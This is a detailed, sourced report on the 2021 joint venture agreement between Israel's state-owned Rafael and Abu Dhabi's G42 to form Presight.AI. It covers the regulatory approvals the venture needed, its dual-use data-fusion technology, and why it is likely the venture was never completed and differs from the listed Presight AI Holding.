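# The Rafael–G42 artificial intelligence joint venture of 2021 (Presight.AI)

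## Rafael, G42 and the opening between Israel and the UAE

On 19 April 2021, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Group 42 (G42) announced a joint venture, Presight.AI, to sell artificial intelligence (AI) and big-data products to customers in fields such as banking, healthcare and public safety. Rafael is an arms maker owned by the Israeli state. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud computing group whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

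Israel and the UAE had no diplomatic relations until August 2020. The Abraham Accords, the agreements by which the UAE and other Arab states normalised relations with Israel that year, let Israeli and Emirati companies do business openly. Abu Dhabi had already been buying Israeli security technology since about 2008, and Rafael and G42 announced their first agreement in July 2020, six weeks before the two governments announced normalisation.

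Presight.AI, the venture with Rafael, is easily confused with Presight AI Holding PLC, a data analytics company that G42 controls. Presight AI Holding has traded on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange since March 2023.

### Rafael

The Israeli government set up a Science Corps in 1948 to handle research and design for its armed forces. In 1958 it reorganised the corps into an autonomous body under the Ministry of Defense and named it Rafael, according to *Rafael Advanced Defense Systems*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Rafael became a limited company only in 2002, so for most of its history it was part of the ministry that bought its weapons. The ministry still owns and oversees it, along with Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), another big state arms maker, according to NTI's *Ministry of Defense*.

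Rafael was owned by the Israeli state when it signed with G42 in 2021. Israeli law classes it as a government company, meaning that the state holds more than half the votes or may appoint more than half the directors. Israeli officials have discussed selling part of Rafael for years. In June 2026 the plan was to sell 30% of the shares to institutional investors and then list the company in Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *Israeli delegation to visit US to promote IAI, Rafael IPOs* (2026). By 2 December 2026 the parties in coalition talks were discussing a sale of up to 49%, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коалиция перемен обсуждает IPO "Авиационной промышленности" и "Рафаэля", чтобы погасить долги* (2026).

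Rafael mainly sells missiles and missile defences. It is the main contractor for Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, and it makes the interceptors for David's Sling with the American company Raytheon. It has sold its Popeye air-to-surface missile to Australia, Turkey, India and South Korea. The business is growing, and Globes put its 2025 revenue at 21.67 billion shekels, its net profit at 1.35 billion and its order backlog at more than 74 billion.

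Rafael's intelligence work better explains why an AI group would want it as a partner. CAAT's *Rafael*, a profile by the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade, describes a significant portfolio of cyberintelligence products and a growing one of AI-assisted weapons. Its examples include a 2020 facial recognition project with the Israeli company Oosto, a joint venture called SightX to develop unmanned vehicles that would use AI to locate people inside buildings, and Rocks, an air-to-surface missile unveiled in 2019 that uses an algorithm to acquire its target. CAAT campaigns against the arms trade and gives no figure for the cyberintelligence portfolio, so "significant" may be an overstatement. All three projects use images or other sensor data to pick out a person or an object, an ability that a police force might also pay for. Engineers and export officials describe technology with both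 civilian and military or intelligence uses as dual-use.

### G42

G42 is much younger than Rafael. It was founded in 2018 and works for government and private clients, according to the Reuters text in Israel Hayom's *Abu Dhabi's G42 forms AI joint venture with Israel's Rafael*. Its chief executive is Peng Xiao. Part of its business is cloud computing, renting out storage and processing power from large data centres. G42 also builds systems for particular industries. Its April 2021 joint press release with its new investor, the American private equity firm Silver Lake (2021), lists healthcare, smart cities, finance, oil and gas, utilities, education, aviation and sports.

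G42 became known for its work in healthcare. In 2020 it led final-stage trials in the UAE and nearby countries of a Covid-19 vaccine from the Chinese state company Sinopharm. It also built a mass testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi in 14 days and worked with the emirate's Department of Health on diagnostics and the vaccine rollout. This work relies on medical and government records, and data analysis for other public agencies is an obvious next product for a company that can handle such records for a whole country.

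G42's ownership is less clear. In November 2020 the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala took a stake of undisclosed size in G42 in exchange for two companies, the cloud and cyber security business Injazat and the data centre operator Khazna, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Until then, G42's executives had said that the company was privately owned but declined to name its owners. G42 presented the deal as an acquisition, with Mubadala "becoming an investor". Carrington (2021), in *Silver Lake invests $800m in Group 42; Cruise to supply Dubai robotaxis*, estimated that the deal added more than 1,000 people to G42's staff.

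Silver Lake followed with an investment in G42 on 14 April 2021, five days before the announcement of Presight.AI. Neither side published the terms, but The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times both put the price at about $800 million. Zawya, which relayed their figures, named Mubadala and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, as shareholders. The sizes of the main shareholders' stakes at that time are not public.

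The board gives a better idea of who had influence. G42 may have been a private company in law, but three of the five directors named in the release with Silver Lake held senior posts in the state or its investment fund. Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman, was the national security adviser, Jassem Al Zaabi ran Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak ran Mubadala. The other two were Xiao and Egon Durban of Silver Lake, who was just joining the board.

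### Security sales before the Accords

The best-known early seller of Israeli security technology to Abu Dhabi was Mati Kochavi, an Israeli entrepreneur who founded the Swiss-based company AGT International in 2007. In 2008 AGT won a contract worth 3 billion dirhams ($816 million) to protect the emirate's vital facilities. Good evidence from both countries supports this. The Emirati newspaper al-Ittihad reported the contract that year, according to *Falcon Eye*, an investigation by the London news site Middle East Eye. Israeli executives later told the financial daily Calcalist that they had guarded oil drilling sites and borders, and The Jerusalem Post relayed their account in English in *Israeli cyber, defense, water projects have brought in billions from UAE*. AGT subcontracted the work to Kochavi's Israeli company, Logic Industries, which flew in dozens of Israelis, including former generals.

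The structure hid the Israeli involvement. The contract holder was Swiss. UAE law required local partners, and AGT had two, Advanced Integrated Systems and Advanced Technical Solutions, which shared office space in an Abu Dhabi tower. AGT's website did not mention the UAE. One of Middle East Eye's sources said Kochavi had commissioned a private jet that flew between Tel Aviv and Abu Dhabi when Israel and the UAE had no official relations.

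Falcon Eye, the surveillance system that gave the investigation its title, is the system in this history most similar to what Presight.AI was meant to sell. Cameras on roads and in public and commercial buildings feed one central system, and software searches the combined data for patterns of behaviour. An anonymous source close to the project told Middle East Eye that "every person is monitored from the moment they leave their doorstep". The system went live in July 2016 with thousands of cameras, according to Global Voices' *Israel's presence at Expo Dubai 2020 is a threat to digital rights* (2021).

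AGT's part in Falcon Eye is less certain than its 2008 contract. Abu Dhabi's three deals for the project, worth $600 million, date from February 2011, and the report that announced them did not name AGT. Middle East Eye linked AGT to the project using unnamed sources and the LinkedIn profile of a former AGT vice-president, who had left by July 2008 and described early work on a city surveillance project with more than 500 cameras and sensors. This is decent evidence that AGT helped plan the system, but weaker evidence of who built it. Global Voices states the link as fact and dates the $816 million contract to 2007, but it cites Middle East Eye for that contract, so it is not independent confirmation.

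Yitzhak Gal, a political economist at Tel Aviv University, said that business of this kind needed "the blessing and participation of state actors", though nobody would admit it. A blocked drone sale supports his claim, at least on the Israeli side. Abu Dhabi paid AGT a $70 million advance for drones, but in 2011 the export department of Israel's defence ministry stopped the delivery. A businessman in Abu Dhabi told Middle East Eye that the ministry feared the know-how would leak to others. The dispute lasted for years.

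Executives cited by Calcalist named several sellers that came after Kochavi, starting with the drone maker Aeronautics, which took over the same type of security work around 2015. They then listed Elbit Systems and IAI, which upgraded the Emirati air force's F-16 fighters, and NSO Group, which sold the UAE its Pegasus phone spyware. Haaretz reported in 2019 that the UAE had bought two surveillance jets through AGT and its partner Advanced Integrated Systems to spy on Iran, in deals worth more than $800 million. The Electronic Intifada (2019), a pro-Palestinian site, repeated the story. Haaretz's figure is so close to the value of the 2008 contract that adding the two together would be unwise.

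Rafael is not on the executives' list, but according to CAAT it acquired Aeronautics in 2019. If the Abu Dhabi work was still under way then, Rafael became involved in it through the acquisition.

### From Covid-19 research to an office in Israel

The pandemic first brought Rafael and G42 together in public. On 2 July 2020 G42 (2020) announced separate memorandums of understanding with Rafael and IAI to explore joint research on Covid-19. It described the two companies, which both make missiles, as "two leading Israeli technology companies". Executives signed the memorandums by video link. Such documents record an intention to cooperate and usually do not commit anyone to spending money.

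The timing was odd because only weeks earlier, as Medical Xpress (2020) noted, the UAE had warned Israel that annexing West Bank land would rule out warmer relations with the Arab world. Yet the UAE's state news agency carried the announcement, so someone in authority was willing to make it public. Given who chaired G42, the government very likely knew in advance. In hindsight, the memorandums look like a trial run for normalisation on a subject few people could object to, though they could have worked as one without any official planning it.

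The memorandums' scientific content was vague. IAI, which signed through its ELTA group, talked about AI, lasers and sensors, according to Israel Defense's *A Historic Agreement*. Rafael promised to explore "new healthcare solutions", according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Rafael and Group 42 join forces to defeat COVID-19* (2020). It is unclear what became of the work. When G42 next described its Covid-19 record that September, it listed a testing laboratory, the vaccine trials and a breath test from the Israeli start-up NanoScent, but not Rafael or IAI. The April 2021 release with Silver Lake also covered G42's pandemic work without mentioning either company. Both would have been natural places to report anything from the memorandums that worked.

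Israel and the UAE announced in August 2020 that they would normalise relations and signed the Accords on 15 September. The main change for companies was that they no longer needed a Swiss address or a silent partner to make contracts. Banks from the two countries agreed to work together, and in October the governments signed an air transport agreement and another to protect each other's investors. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE and Israel*, a list of achievements updated in September 2021, includes dozens of deals, from diamonds to football. Two of its six technology entries involve Israeli state arms makers: a March 2021 memorandum between IAI and the Emirati arms group EDGE on defences against drones, and the G42 venture with Rafael. Even Kochavi's old business in the Gulf had become respectable, and CTech's *Mati Kochavi* (2021), a profile on an Israeli technology news site, gave his early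 ties with Gulf states as one of three notable facts about him.

Arms sales also became public. By 2022 Elbit had a subsidiary in the UAE and a $53 million contract to supply avionics to the Emirati air force, according to the Middle East Research and Information Project's *The Military Industrial Backbone of Normalization* (2025). The Accords made it possible to announce a deal with a company like Rafael, but Israel's state-owned firms were slower to set up businesses in the UAE than Elbit, which is publicly traded. When Controp, a state-owned maker of surveillance cameras, set up an Abu Dhabi subsidiary, it was the first Israeli state-owned defence company to do so since normalisation, according to Middle East Eye's *Israeli state-owned defence firm opens regional arm*.

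G42 was among the quickest to use the opening. It announced the NanoScent partnership on 19 August 2020, within a week of the news of normalisation. On 10 September, five days before the Accords were signed, G42 said it was establishing a wholly owned subsidiary in Israel, which would be the first office there of any UAE company. The office was to give G42 access to Israeli engineers and technology and to help Israeli companies enter the Emirati market. G42 listed its fields as healthcare and Covid-19 diagnostics, AI research, farming and water technology, smart cities and renewable energy, but did not list defence. Seven months later, it announced its joint venture with Rafael.

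## What the 2021 agreement said and what approval it needed

Rafael's chief executive, Yoav Har-Even, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, signed the agreement in Herzliya, just north of Tel Aviv. They announced it on 19 April 2021, a day after the signing, according to Globes' *Rafael sets up joint AI venture with UAE's G42*. The UAE's ambassador to Israel, Mohamed Mahmoud Al Khaja, attended, as did Maoz Ben Ari, who ran G42's Israeli office, and Sean Teo, whom the companies presented as chief executive of Presight.AI.

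Presight.AI had a chief executive before the authorities had approved the venture. In the joint statement, which Aviation & Defence Universe (2021) printed in full, the companies announced an agreement "to form" a joint venture, subject to approval by Israeli and Emirati authorities. Some press coverage overstated the agreement. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi's G42 forms big data JV with Israeli defence company Rafael* reported that G42 had already formed the venture, and Bloomberg's *UAE's G42 sets up data JV with Israel's Rafael* (2021) reported that it was already set up.

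### What the partners promised

Presight.AI was to open a research and development centre in Israel and hire local engineers to work on products for banking, healthcare, public safety and other sectors. Xiao said the customers would be in Israel, the UAE and elsewhere. The companies did not give the centre's size, location or opening date, or name any customers.

The companies were also vague about who would contribute what, promising only to combine their "knowledge, personnel, technology, and resources". Globes gave more detail, listing AI, big data, cybersecurity, image processing, space technology, and gathering and processing intelligence for Rafael, and AI expertise and cloud computing for G42. It called G42's cloud the biggest and strongest in the region, while the companies had said only that it was "set to become" the largest. The natural split would have been for Rafael to supply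 analysis software and G42 to supply data centres and Gulf customers, but neither company said so.

### Wisdom Stone

Wisdom Stone is the only Rafael product that the companies named in their statement, so it is the best clue to what Presight.AI might have sold. It is a data fusion platform, software that draws records from many databases and lets analysts search them together. Rafael built it for armed forces, homeland security bodies, intelligence agencies, other government organisations and large corporations, according to Israel Defense's *Cyberspace is the Battlefield of the Civilian Realm*, an interview with Ariel Karo. Karo ran Rafael's directorate for intelligence and surveillance systems and had earlier been the Israeli army's chief intelligence officer. Rafael signed its first major deal for the technology in late 2015.

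Rafael staff have also talked about a "Philosopher's Stone", probably the same product under another translation of its Hebrew name. Karo used that name at a conference in Tel Aviv and said Rafael had based the platform on "intelligence agencies' most advanced tools", according to Calcalist's *It's Not About Getting the Data, It's About Making the Data Valuable*.

The head of Rafael's big data line, identified only as Yodi B., explained how the software works in Israel Defense's *Operational Data Fusion*. It takes in structured data, such as tables, and unstructured data, such as free text, and converts everything to a common format. It then indexes the data, puts it in a single pool and runs several algorithms on it. An analyst and an officer in the field can look at the same results in real time. B. gave the example of catching a particular person at an airport. The magazine compared the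 system with that of Palantir, an American company known for its close ties to US intelligence agencies. Rafael had sold its system to states and to an international bank, and some customers had tens of thousands of users.

Two of B.'s remarks suggest why G42 might have been a good partner. B. said Rafael was working on a cloud version that customers could use as a service, and G42 owned data centres. B. also said Rafael could install the system without seeing the customer's data, which would matter to any Emirati agency considering buying from an Israeli arms maker.

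### What the companies did not disclose

Rafael and G42 did not say how they would divide the shares, how much each would invest, who would control the board, who would own the technology or where they would register the company. The MergerLinks deal database entry *G42 and Rafael to form Presight.AI* (2021) confirms only that they kept the financial terms private.

Rafael has disclosed more about a similar company, the AI firm SightX, which it co-founded in September 2020, taking half the shares. According to Rafael's accounts for that year, it would put in $8 million and order about $12 million of development work over 30 months. These details appear in the State Comptroller of Israel's *תהליכי אישור הקמת חברות ורכישת מניות בחברות קיימות על ידי חברות ממשלתיות* (2022), an audit of how state-owned defence companies get permission to found companies or buy shares in them.

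The rights to the technology may be the most important gap. If Rafael only licensed Wisdom Stone to the venture, it could have taken the software back in a dispute, but G42 might have kept a working copy if Rafael handed over the source code.

Rafael would probably have held half of Presight.AI or less if the company had been registered in Israel. At the end of 2020, Rafael held exactly half of 14 of its 39 active affiliates, and 13 of those 14 were in Israel. It had no majority stake in any Israeli affiliate. Israeli law treats a company as a government subsidiary if Rafael holds more than half of it, and government subsidiaries must usually buy goods and services through public tenders. Rafael told the regulator in 2013 that it structured its purchases to avoid this. Its share is harder to guess if the partners planned to register Presight.AI in Abu Dhabi, because Rafael did not hold exactly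 half of any of its nine affiliates in Asia and Australia.

### Civilian or defence

Globes placed the venture "in the civilian sector", but the defence publisher Mönch, working from the same announcement, wrote "multiple sectors, including defence" in *Best-in-Class Solutions for Banking, Healthcare, Public Safety and Others*. The joint statement contains neither phrase. Xiao spoke of "commercial sectors", while Har-Even said Rafael had developed its AI for both defence and commercial uses. Middle East Forum's *Israel and UAE Defense Companies Partner on Artificial Intelligence* called both partners defence companies, a label G42 did not use for itself. Bloomberg expected the work on data to also bring the two countries closer in security.

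Globes was probably nearer to what the partners meant to sell at first, since they named no military customer or product. But "public safety" covers police forces and interior ministries, which want nearly the same things from data analysis as an intelligence service does. Israel Defense's article on Wisdom Stone described how agencies look for early signs of terrorism by comparing social media, border police records and mobile phone traffic. The same records could help a police force find a missing child or a secret police force find out who went to a protest. Public safety analytics counts as dual-use because the same software could do both, with only the databases and search terms changing.

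Rafael had already offered Wisdom Stone for very different purposes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it proposed the system, which intelligence agencies typically use, to Israel's Health Ministry, according to Calcalist's *Rafael Tailors AI Big Data Tech to Combat Coronavirus*. A brochure from the network equipment maker Mellanox marketed Wisdom Stone as part of a machine learning platform and listed fraud protection and smart cities as uses for such technology.

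In 2023 Rafael launched Puzzle, a military software suite that combines data from many sensors, identifies targets and assigns weapons to them, as Savage (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes. There is no sign that Puzzle was developed from Wisdom Stone or the G42 venture, but the methods are similar.

### Permission to form a company

Rafael needed the Israeli government's approval and the Defence Ministry's consent to set up Presight.AI. The Government Companies Law of 1975 requires the government's approval whenever a government company founds another company, alone or with others. Ministers make the proposal, and the Government Companies Authority, which supervises state-owned companies, attaches its opinion.

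A legal official from the defence establishment told the State Comptroller that the government must approve such deals because they fall outside a company's ordinary business and could damage its finances. Rafael's record supports that argument, as by the end of 2020 it had lost about 195 million shekels on companies it had founded or bought into since 2017.

In December 2008 the government created a shortcut for smaller deals, known as the green track. Under it, the government approved in advance any stake of 20% to 50%, provided that Rafael risked no more than $25 million on one company and $50 million a year in total. Rafael's legal adviser, its board, the Defence Ministry and the head of the Authority still had to agree. The ministry and the Authority each had 30 days to object, but they could keep asking for more documents, so the process had no firm time limit.

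The green track also required a new company to follow the Defence Ministry's security rules and stay within an approved field of activity. Any material change of field needed a new decision. If Presight.AI had won approval this way for banking and healthcare, it could not have moved into defence without a new decision. But outsiders cannot tell whether the venture qualified for the green track without knowing Rafael's stake and investment.

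On average, Rafael waited about 6.5 months from its board's decision to the Authority's approval, and about 10 months to the government's. These were alternative routes, so the waits were not consecutive. The averages are based on only six deals between 2017 and 2020.

| Company | Country | Final approval | Months after board approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRA | Australia | Government | 13.5 |
| Aeronautics | Israel | Government | 7 |
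| Kanfit | Israel | Authority | 12 |
| Mobile Group | Israel | Authority | 10.5 |
| JPI | Israel | Authority | 2 |
| SightX | Israel | Authority | 2 |

The figure for JPI, an engine maker, looks doubtful because the Comptroller's own dates for it, May 2019 and July 2020, are 14 months apart. Unless one of those dates is a misprint, the average wait for the Authority was more than nine months.

SightX is the closest match to Presight.AI in technology, and its approval took only two months, but it had no foreign partner chaired by another country's national security adviser. If Rafael's board approved Presight.AI around the time of the signing, final approval would, by the Comptroller's averages, have come in November 2021 on the green track, or in February 2022 if the government had to decide.

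A refusal would have been unusual. In August 2021 officials wrote that the government had approved every such request to reach it in the previous three years, and that the same was true of the green track. Delay was the bigger risk. The state arms maker IAI waited between a year and a half and two years for ministers to consider three planned subsidiaries in Europe and Asia. The Authority blamed the ministers' priorities and a period in which their committee did not meet. The Comptroller added that Israel had held several elections in 2020 and 2021. Two other IAI deals had to leave the green track because the Authority had no head, and ministers approved them only in February 2021, two months before Rafael signed with G42.

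Rafael's agreement with G42 depended on government approval. Delays in getting such approval put partners off. IAI complained that potential partners disliked contracts with this condition, and that it weakened IAI's position in negotiations.

A government company could avoid these approvals by founding a company through a foreign subsidiary, as Rafael had done in Singapore and the United States. IAI turned to the same method when its three subsidiaries stalled. Rafael probably did not plan to use it for Presight.AI, since Har-Even signed for the parent company and the partners said they needed Israeli approval.

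In August 2021 the government decided to amend the 1975 law to shorten approvals and to lift the green track's spending limits for companies that would not become government subsidiaries. However, the economic bill that went to parliament at the end of that month did not include the amendment. In November the Authority told the Comptroller that it was still working on it, so Presight.AI would have faced the old rules for at least its first seven months.

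The Comptroller's list of Rafael's deals ends in 2020, so it does not include the G42 venture. The auditors could have mentioned the venture elsewhere, because they worked until August 2021 and gathered further information until November, but they did not do so when they discussed Rafael's strategy and investments. The state withheld parts of the audit for security reasons, so this omission is weak evidence about whether Rafael ever applied for approval.

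### Export controls

Even with permission to form the company, Rafael would have needed separate approval to give it technology. Under Israel's Defense Export Control Law of 2007, exporters need a licence from the Defence Ministry to send defence equipment, know-how or services abroad. The Defence Ministry also controls dual-use exports to military and security users, while the Economy Ministry controls those to civilian users. These controls would have applied even with the research centre in Israel if its work went to G42 or to customers in the Gulf. The Defence Ministry had already blocked a sale of AGT's drones to Abu Dhabi in 2011.

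Wisdom Stone itself may have been easier to export. B. told Israel Defense that Rafael had worked with the Defence Ministry to adapt the Philosopher's Stone for civilian customers. He said the system was therefore no longer "under supervision" and Rafael could compete with it anywhere in the world. That is only Rafael's account, and it covers a finished product. Source code, engineering know-how or a new version for a Gulf police force might still have needed a licence.

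## What became of the joint venture

Rafael and G42 probably never completed Presight.AI, although neither company is known to have said so. There is no known announcement that the authorities approved the venture, that the partners registered a company or opened the research centre in Israel, that a customer bought anything from the venture, or that the partners dissolved it. G42 meanwhile built a large data analytics company under almost the same name, and that company's accounts are the best available evidence of what happened.

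### The months after the signing

The UAE Embassy's list of achievements still included the venture in September 2021. This is weak evidence of progress, since the entry may have been left over from April.

Rafael and G42 introduced Sean Teo as chief executive of Presight.AI in April 2021. But Thomas Pramotedham, who had earlier run the mapping software company Esri Singapore, has been chief executive of a G42-backed "Presight.ai" since May 2021, according to The Org's *Thomas Pramotedham*, a profile on a careers website. If the date is right, either G42 replaced Teo within weeks or it had two businesses with nearly the same name and different chief executives. The Org is a weak source for an exact start date because people sometimes give the month they joined a group, not the month they took a particular post. It is unclear what Teo and Maoz Ben Ari, who ran G42's Israeli office, did next.

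A second executive, Adel Alsharji, also joined Presight in 2021, according to the company's leadership page. The accounts make it more likely that he and Pramotedham joined a business G42 already owned than that they joined the venture with Rafael.

### Where the listed Presight came from

Presight AI Holding PLC, the listed Presight, was founded after the agreement with Rafael. G42 incorporated it on 12 December 2022 in Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone, according to Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the years ended 31 December 2022*. Three days later, the new company agreed to take over several existing G42 companies for a nominal price. One of them was Presight AI Ltd, whose name is even closer to the venture's. The sellers were G42 and another company it controlled, so Rafael sold no shares in that deal.

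The business inside these companies was older than Rafael's venture. On 1 January 2021, more than three months before Rafael signed, they took over running projects with net assets of $114.9 million from another G42 company. They already had $110.1 million in retained earnings on that date. Their revenue for 2021 was $363.2 million, almost all of it from related parties, a category that includes other G42 companies and the Abu Dhabi government. A venture still waiting for approval in April 2021 could hardly have earned that much by December. The listed Presight therefore grew out of G42's own contracts, and Rafael's venture could have been at most a small addition to it.

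This history also explains why the listed Presight has two founding dates. FAB Securities' *Presight AI Holding PLC* (2024), a broker's note, gives 2020, while the company's directors give 2022 in Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025*. The first is the date of the business and the second that of the holding company, and neither matches the April 2021 agreement. Mansoor Al Mansoori, then chairman, said G42 had "initially conceived" the business in 2020. He was promoting a share sale at the time and had reason to make the company sound established, but the retained earnings support his claim.

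On 6 March 2023, soon after the reorganisation, Presight (2023) announced that it would offer about 1.36 billion new shares, or 24.24% of the company. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, promised to buy some of them. Trading began on 27 March, and Presight put the proceeds at about $496 million. In the 6 March announcement, Presight promoted its work on Covid-19 and at Expo 2020 Dubai but did not mention Rafael or Israel. This omission is only weak evidence that Rafael had no part in the company, because mentioning an Israeli arms maker might have put off some investors in the Gulf.

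G42 has kept control throughout. It held 99% of the shares just before the flotation and 71% in July 2024, when FAB Securities listed the other large holders as International Tech Group, with 15%, and the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), with 4%. Professional and retail investors held the remaining 10%. Rafael is not among the named shareholders. G42 also planned a separate sale to institutions that would reduce its holding from 70.5% to about 68.5%, and later announced that it had completed the sale.

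### Looking for Rafael in the accounts

The lists of group companies in the 2022 and 2025 accounts, which cover four year-ends, show no sign that Rafael owned part of any subsidiary.

| Year-end | Stake in Presight AI Ltd | Israeli subsidiaries | Joint ventures listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100% (restated) | None | None |
| 2022 | 100% | None | None |
| 2024 | 100% | None | None |
| 2025 | 100% | None | Takamul Digital Solutions Management (40%) |

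The figures for 2021 deserve less weight than the others because the listed Presight did not exist that year, and its accountants presented the companies as if they had always belonged together. But they still recorded only a 60% stake in JTO Holding SPV for 2021, even though JTO had no operations that year. If Rafael had owned half of Presight AI Ltd at the end of 2021, its share should have appeared in the same way.

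Presight does not name JTO's other shareholder, which owns 40%. On 20 October 2020, a G42 company and this partner agreed to set up a business in AI research and project management, and the partner promised to contribute intellectual property. The partner assigned the rights to that property to JTO in April 2022. JTO earned $80 million in revenue that year, nearly all of it profit. The partner's share of the profit was $32 million.

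An Israeli technology company would fit this description, particularly as the two sides signed only five weeks after the Abraham Accords. Rafael is an unlikely candidate because it signed its agreement with G42 six months later, and for a research centre in Israel, while JTO is an Abu Dhabi company. Rafael cannot be ruled out completely without the partner's name, but even if it were the partner, JTO would be a different deal from Presight.AI.

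The only joint venture in the table, Takamul, is also based in Abu Dhabi. The listed Presight invested in it on 10 July 2025, more than four years after the agreement with Rafael, and Takamul had no operations that year.

The group's locations also do not fit the 2021 plan for research and sales in Israel. At the end of 2025, the listed Presight had 789 employees, subsidiaries in the UAE, Kazakhstan and Jordan, and a new branch in Albania. Its annual revenue was 3.03 billion dirhams ($825 million). In its 2024 note, FAB Securities listed offices in Abu Dhabi, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. It also named 15 countries where the company worked or had clients, not including Israel.

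It is harder to tell whether the listed Presight uses any of Rafael's technology. Its main product, a platform called Transformative Analytics Quotient (TAQ), lets customers search text, images, audio, video and location data together. Wisdom Stone, Rafael's data fusion product, does much the same job, but so do products from other companies, including Palantir. Presight calls TAQ proprietary. The group added only $1.4 million of software to its books in 2021 and $44,000 in 2022, so it probably did not buy a major system from Rafael outright in those years. It could have paid for a licence through its subcontractors, which cost it $126.6 million in 2021, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

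### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the partners never completed the venture. That would explain why the signing was publicised but the available evidence shows no later approval, research centre or customers, and why G42 was free to use the name for a company of its own.

It is less clear why the venture would have failed, and neither partner has given a public reason. At the usual pace, final approval would have come by about February 2022. By then, G42's own analytics business was earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so one guess is that G42 decided it no longer needed a partner. Other guesses are that the two sides disagreed over who would own the technology, or that Israeli officials objected.

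A general retreat from Israel is a less convincing reason. In June 2023, CTech reported that G42 and Viola, an Israeli technology investment group, were starting a joint venture called Global Valley. G42 said the venture would supply clients with technology staff and ready-made research centres. G42 was still willing to go into business with Israelis two years after it signed with Rafael. Unlike Rafael, Viola did not need ministers' permission to found a company.

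Another possibility is that the partners formed Presight.AI and Rafael later left. This would have required an approval, a period in which Rafael held shares, and then a sale or closure, but no public trace of any of these steps is known. The timing would also have been tight if the venture's company was Presight AI Ltd. According to the restated figures, G42 owned all of that company by the end of 2021, so Rafael would have had about eight months to obtain approval, take its shares and give them up. Approval alone would usually have taken most of that time.

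If the restated figures are unreliable, Rafael could have been involved in the company until mid-December 2022, when G42 transferred it to the listed group. Twenty months would have been long enough for the venture to begin and end. The partners could also have set up a separate company and closed it before then, and the listed Presight's accounts would not show it. A short-lived venture is possible, but it would require several events for which there is no evidence.

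The last explanation is that Presight.AI survives outside the listed group. The listed Presight's accounts cannot rule this out because they cover only companies in which it has a stake. G42 could, for example, have held its share of the venture through the Israeli subsidiary it announced in 2020.

G42 has kept a joint venture outside the listed group before. In 2020 it and ADNOC founded AIQ, which makes AI software for the oil industry, and the listed Presight did not acquire its 51% stake until 2024. According to JPT, an oil industry journal, G42 had held 40% of AIQ and ADNOC 60%, and ADNOC gave up 11% in return for 4% of the listed Presight. The listed company's accounts then recorded AIQ as a subsidiary, but no similar public record is known for Presight.AI.

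A surviving Presight.AI would also be in an awkward position, selling data analytics to banks and public agencies while one of its owners controlled a much larger company with nearly the same name and the same kinds of customers. Rafael and G42 had announced a commercial business, which would need publicity to find buyers, unlike a secret defence project. The best sources for testing this explanation would be Israel's companies register and Rafael's accounts from 2021 onwards, which should cover any stake Rafael held.

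### Why the two companies are confused

Some reports still treat "Presight" as a company that Rafael helped to found. On 13 August 2026, the newspaper Al-Manar carried an investigation by the Arabic news site Arabi Post into the spread of Israeli security technology through Emirati companies. The investigation described "Presight" as a joint venture founded by G42 and Rafael, and its founding as one of the most prominent results of the period after the Accords.

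This is misleading in two ways. Rafael and G42 agreed to form a venture, but there is no evidence that they founded it. The listed company is also commonly called "Presight", so many readers will assume that Rafael co-founded a business now trading on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange. Arabi Post said it had drawn on company records and stock exchange documents, but the listed Presight's accounts show that G42 assembled the business from its own companies.

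Anyone who read the press coverage could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that Rafael's venture had gone public. The Reuters report of April 2021 and the headline of Israel Defense's *Rafael, UAE's Group 42 form joint venture for development of AI* both gave the impression that the venture already existed. Two years later, Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi's G42 to launch IPO for second subsidiary presight.ai* used the venture's name, in lower case, for the company that was about to float. The listed company, Presight, also uses that name as its web address.

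It is unclear whether G42 first chose the name Presight.AI for the joint venture or for its own analytics business. The company G42 took public in 2023 was its own, and there is no evidence that Rafael ever held a share in it.

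## What the venture shows about G42's security ties

The agreement between Rafael and G42 is good evidence of political trust. Rafael, a state-owned Israeli arms maker, was willing to start a business with a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and to include public safety among the venture's markets. Mohamed Al Khaja, the Emirati ambassador at the signing, described the deal as "not just two companies coming together", and Har-Even called it first and foremost a leap in relations between the two countries, according to Middle East Forum.

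The agreement is poor evidence that the partners shared military technology. They probably never completed the venture, they named no military product, and Rafael would have needed export licences for anything sensitive. G42's staff may have learned something about Wisdom Stone during the talks, but no known source describes a demonstration, a delivery or a licence.

### EDGE's deals in Israel

EDGE, a state-owned Emirati arms group, had made a much more openly military deal five weeks earlier. On 11 March 2021 it announced a memorandum of understanding with IAI to develop defences against drones. Lappin's *IAI, Edge announce first Israeli-Emirati defence co-operation* called this the first collaboration between defence companies from the two countries since normalisation. IAI said the system would use radar, optical and radio sensors to find and identify a drone, and could then jam it, take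 it over by hacking, or destroy it with guns, missiles, lasers or electromagnetic weapons, all with little or no human involvement.

EDGE and IAI had just spoken openly about weapons, even though they signed only a memorandum. Rafael and G42 named none when they promised to form a company. Rafael could have been just as open if it had simply wanted to sell arms technology to Abu Dhabi, so Presight.AI is less likely to have been a disguised arms deal. Intelligence work is harder to rule out, because both governments would have more reason to hide it than to hide a defence against drones.

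EDGE later tried to buy a stake in Thirdeye Systems, an Israeli company whose optical systems use AI to recognise objects. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $10 million for 30% of the company (Al-Monitor, 2025). Rose, writing for Reuters, called this a rare public Emirati investment in Israel since the start of the Gaza war. The companies also planned a $12 million joint venture, with 51% for EDGE, 43% for Thirdeye and 6% for an unnamed third party.

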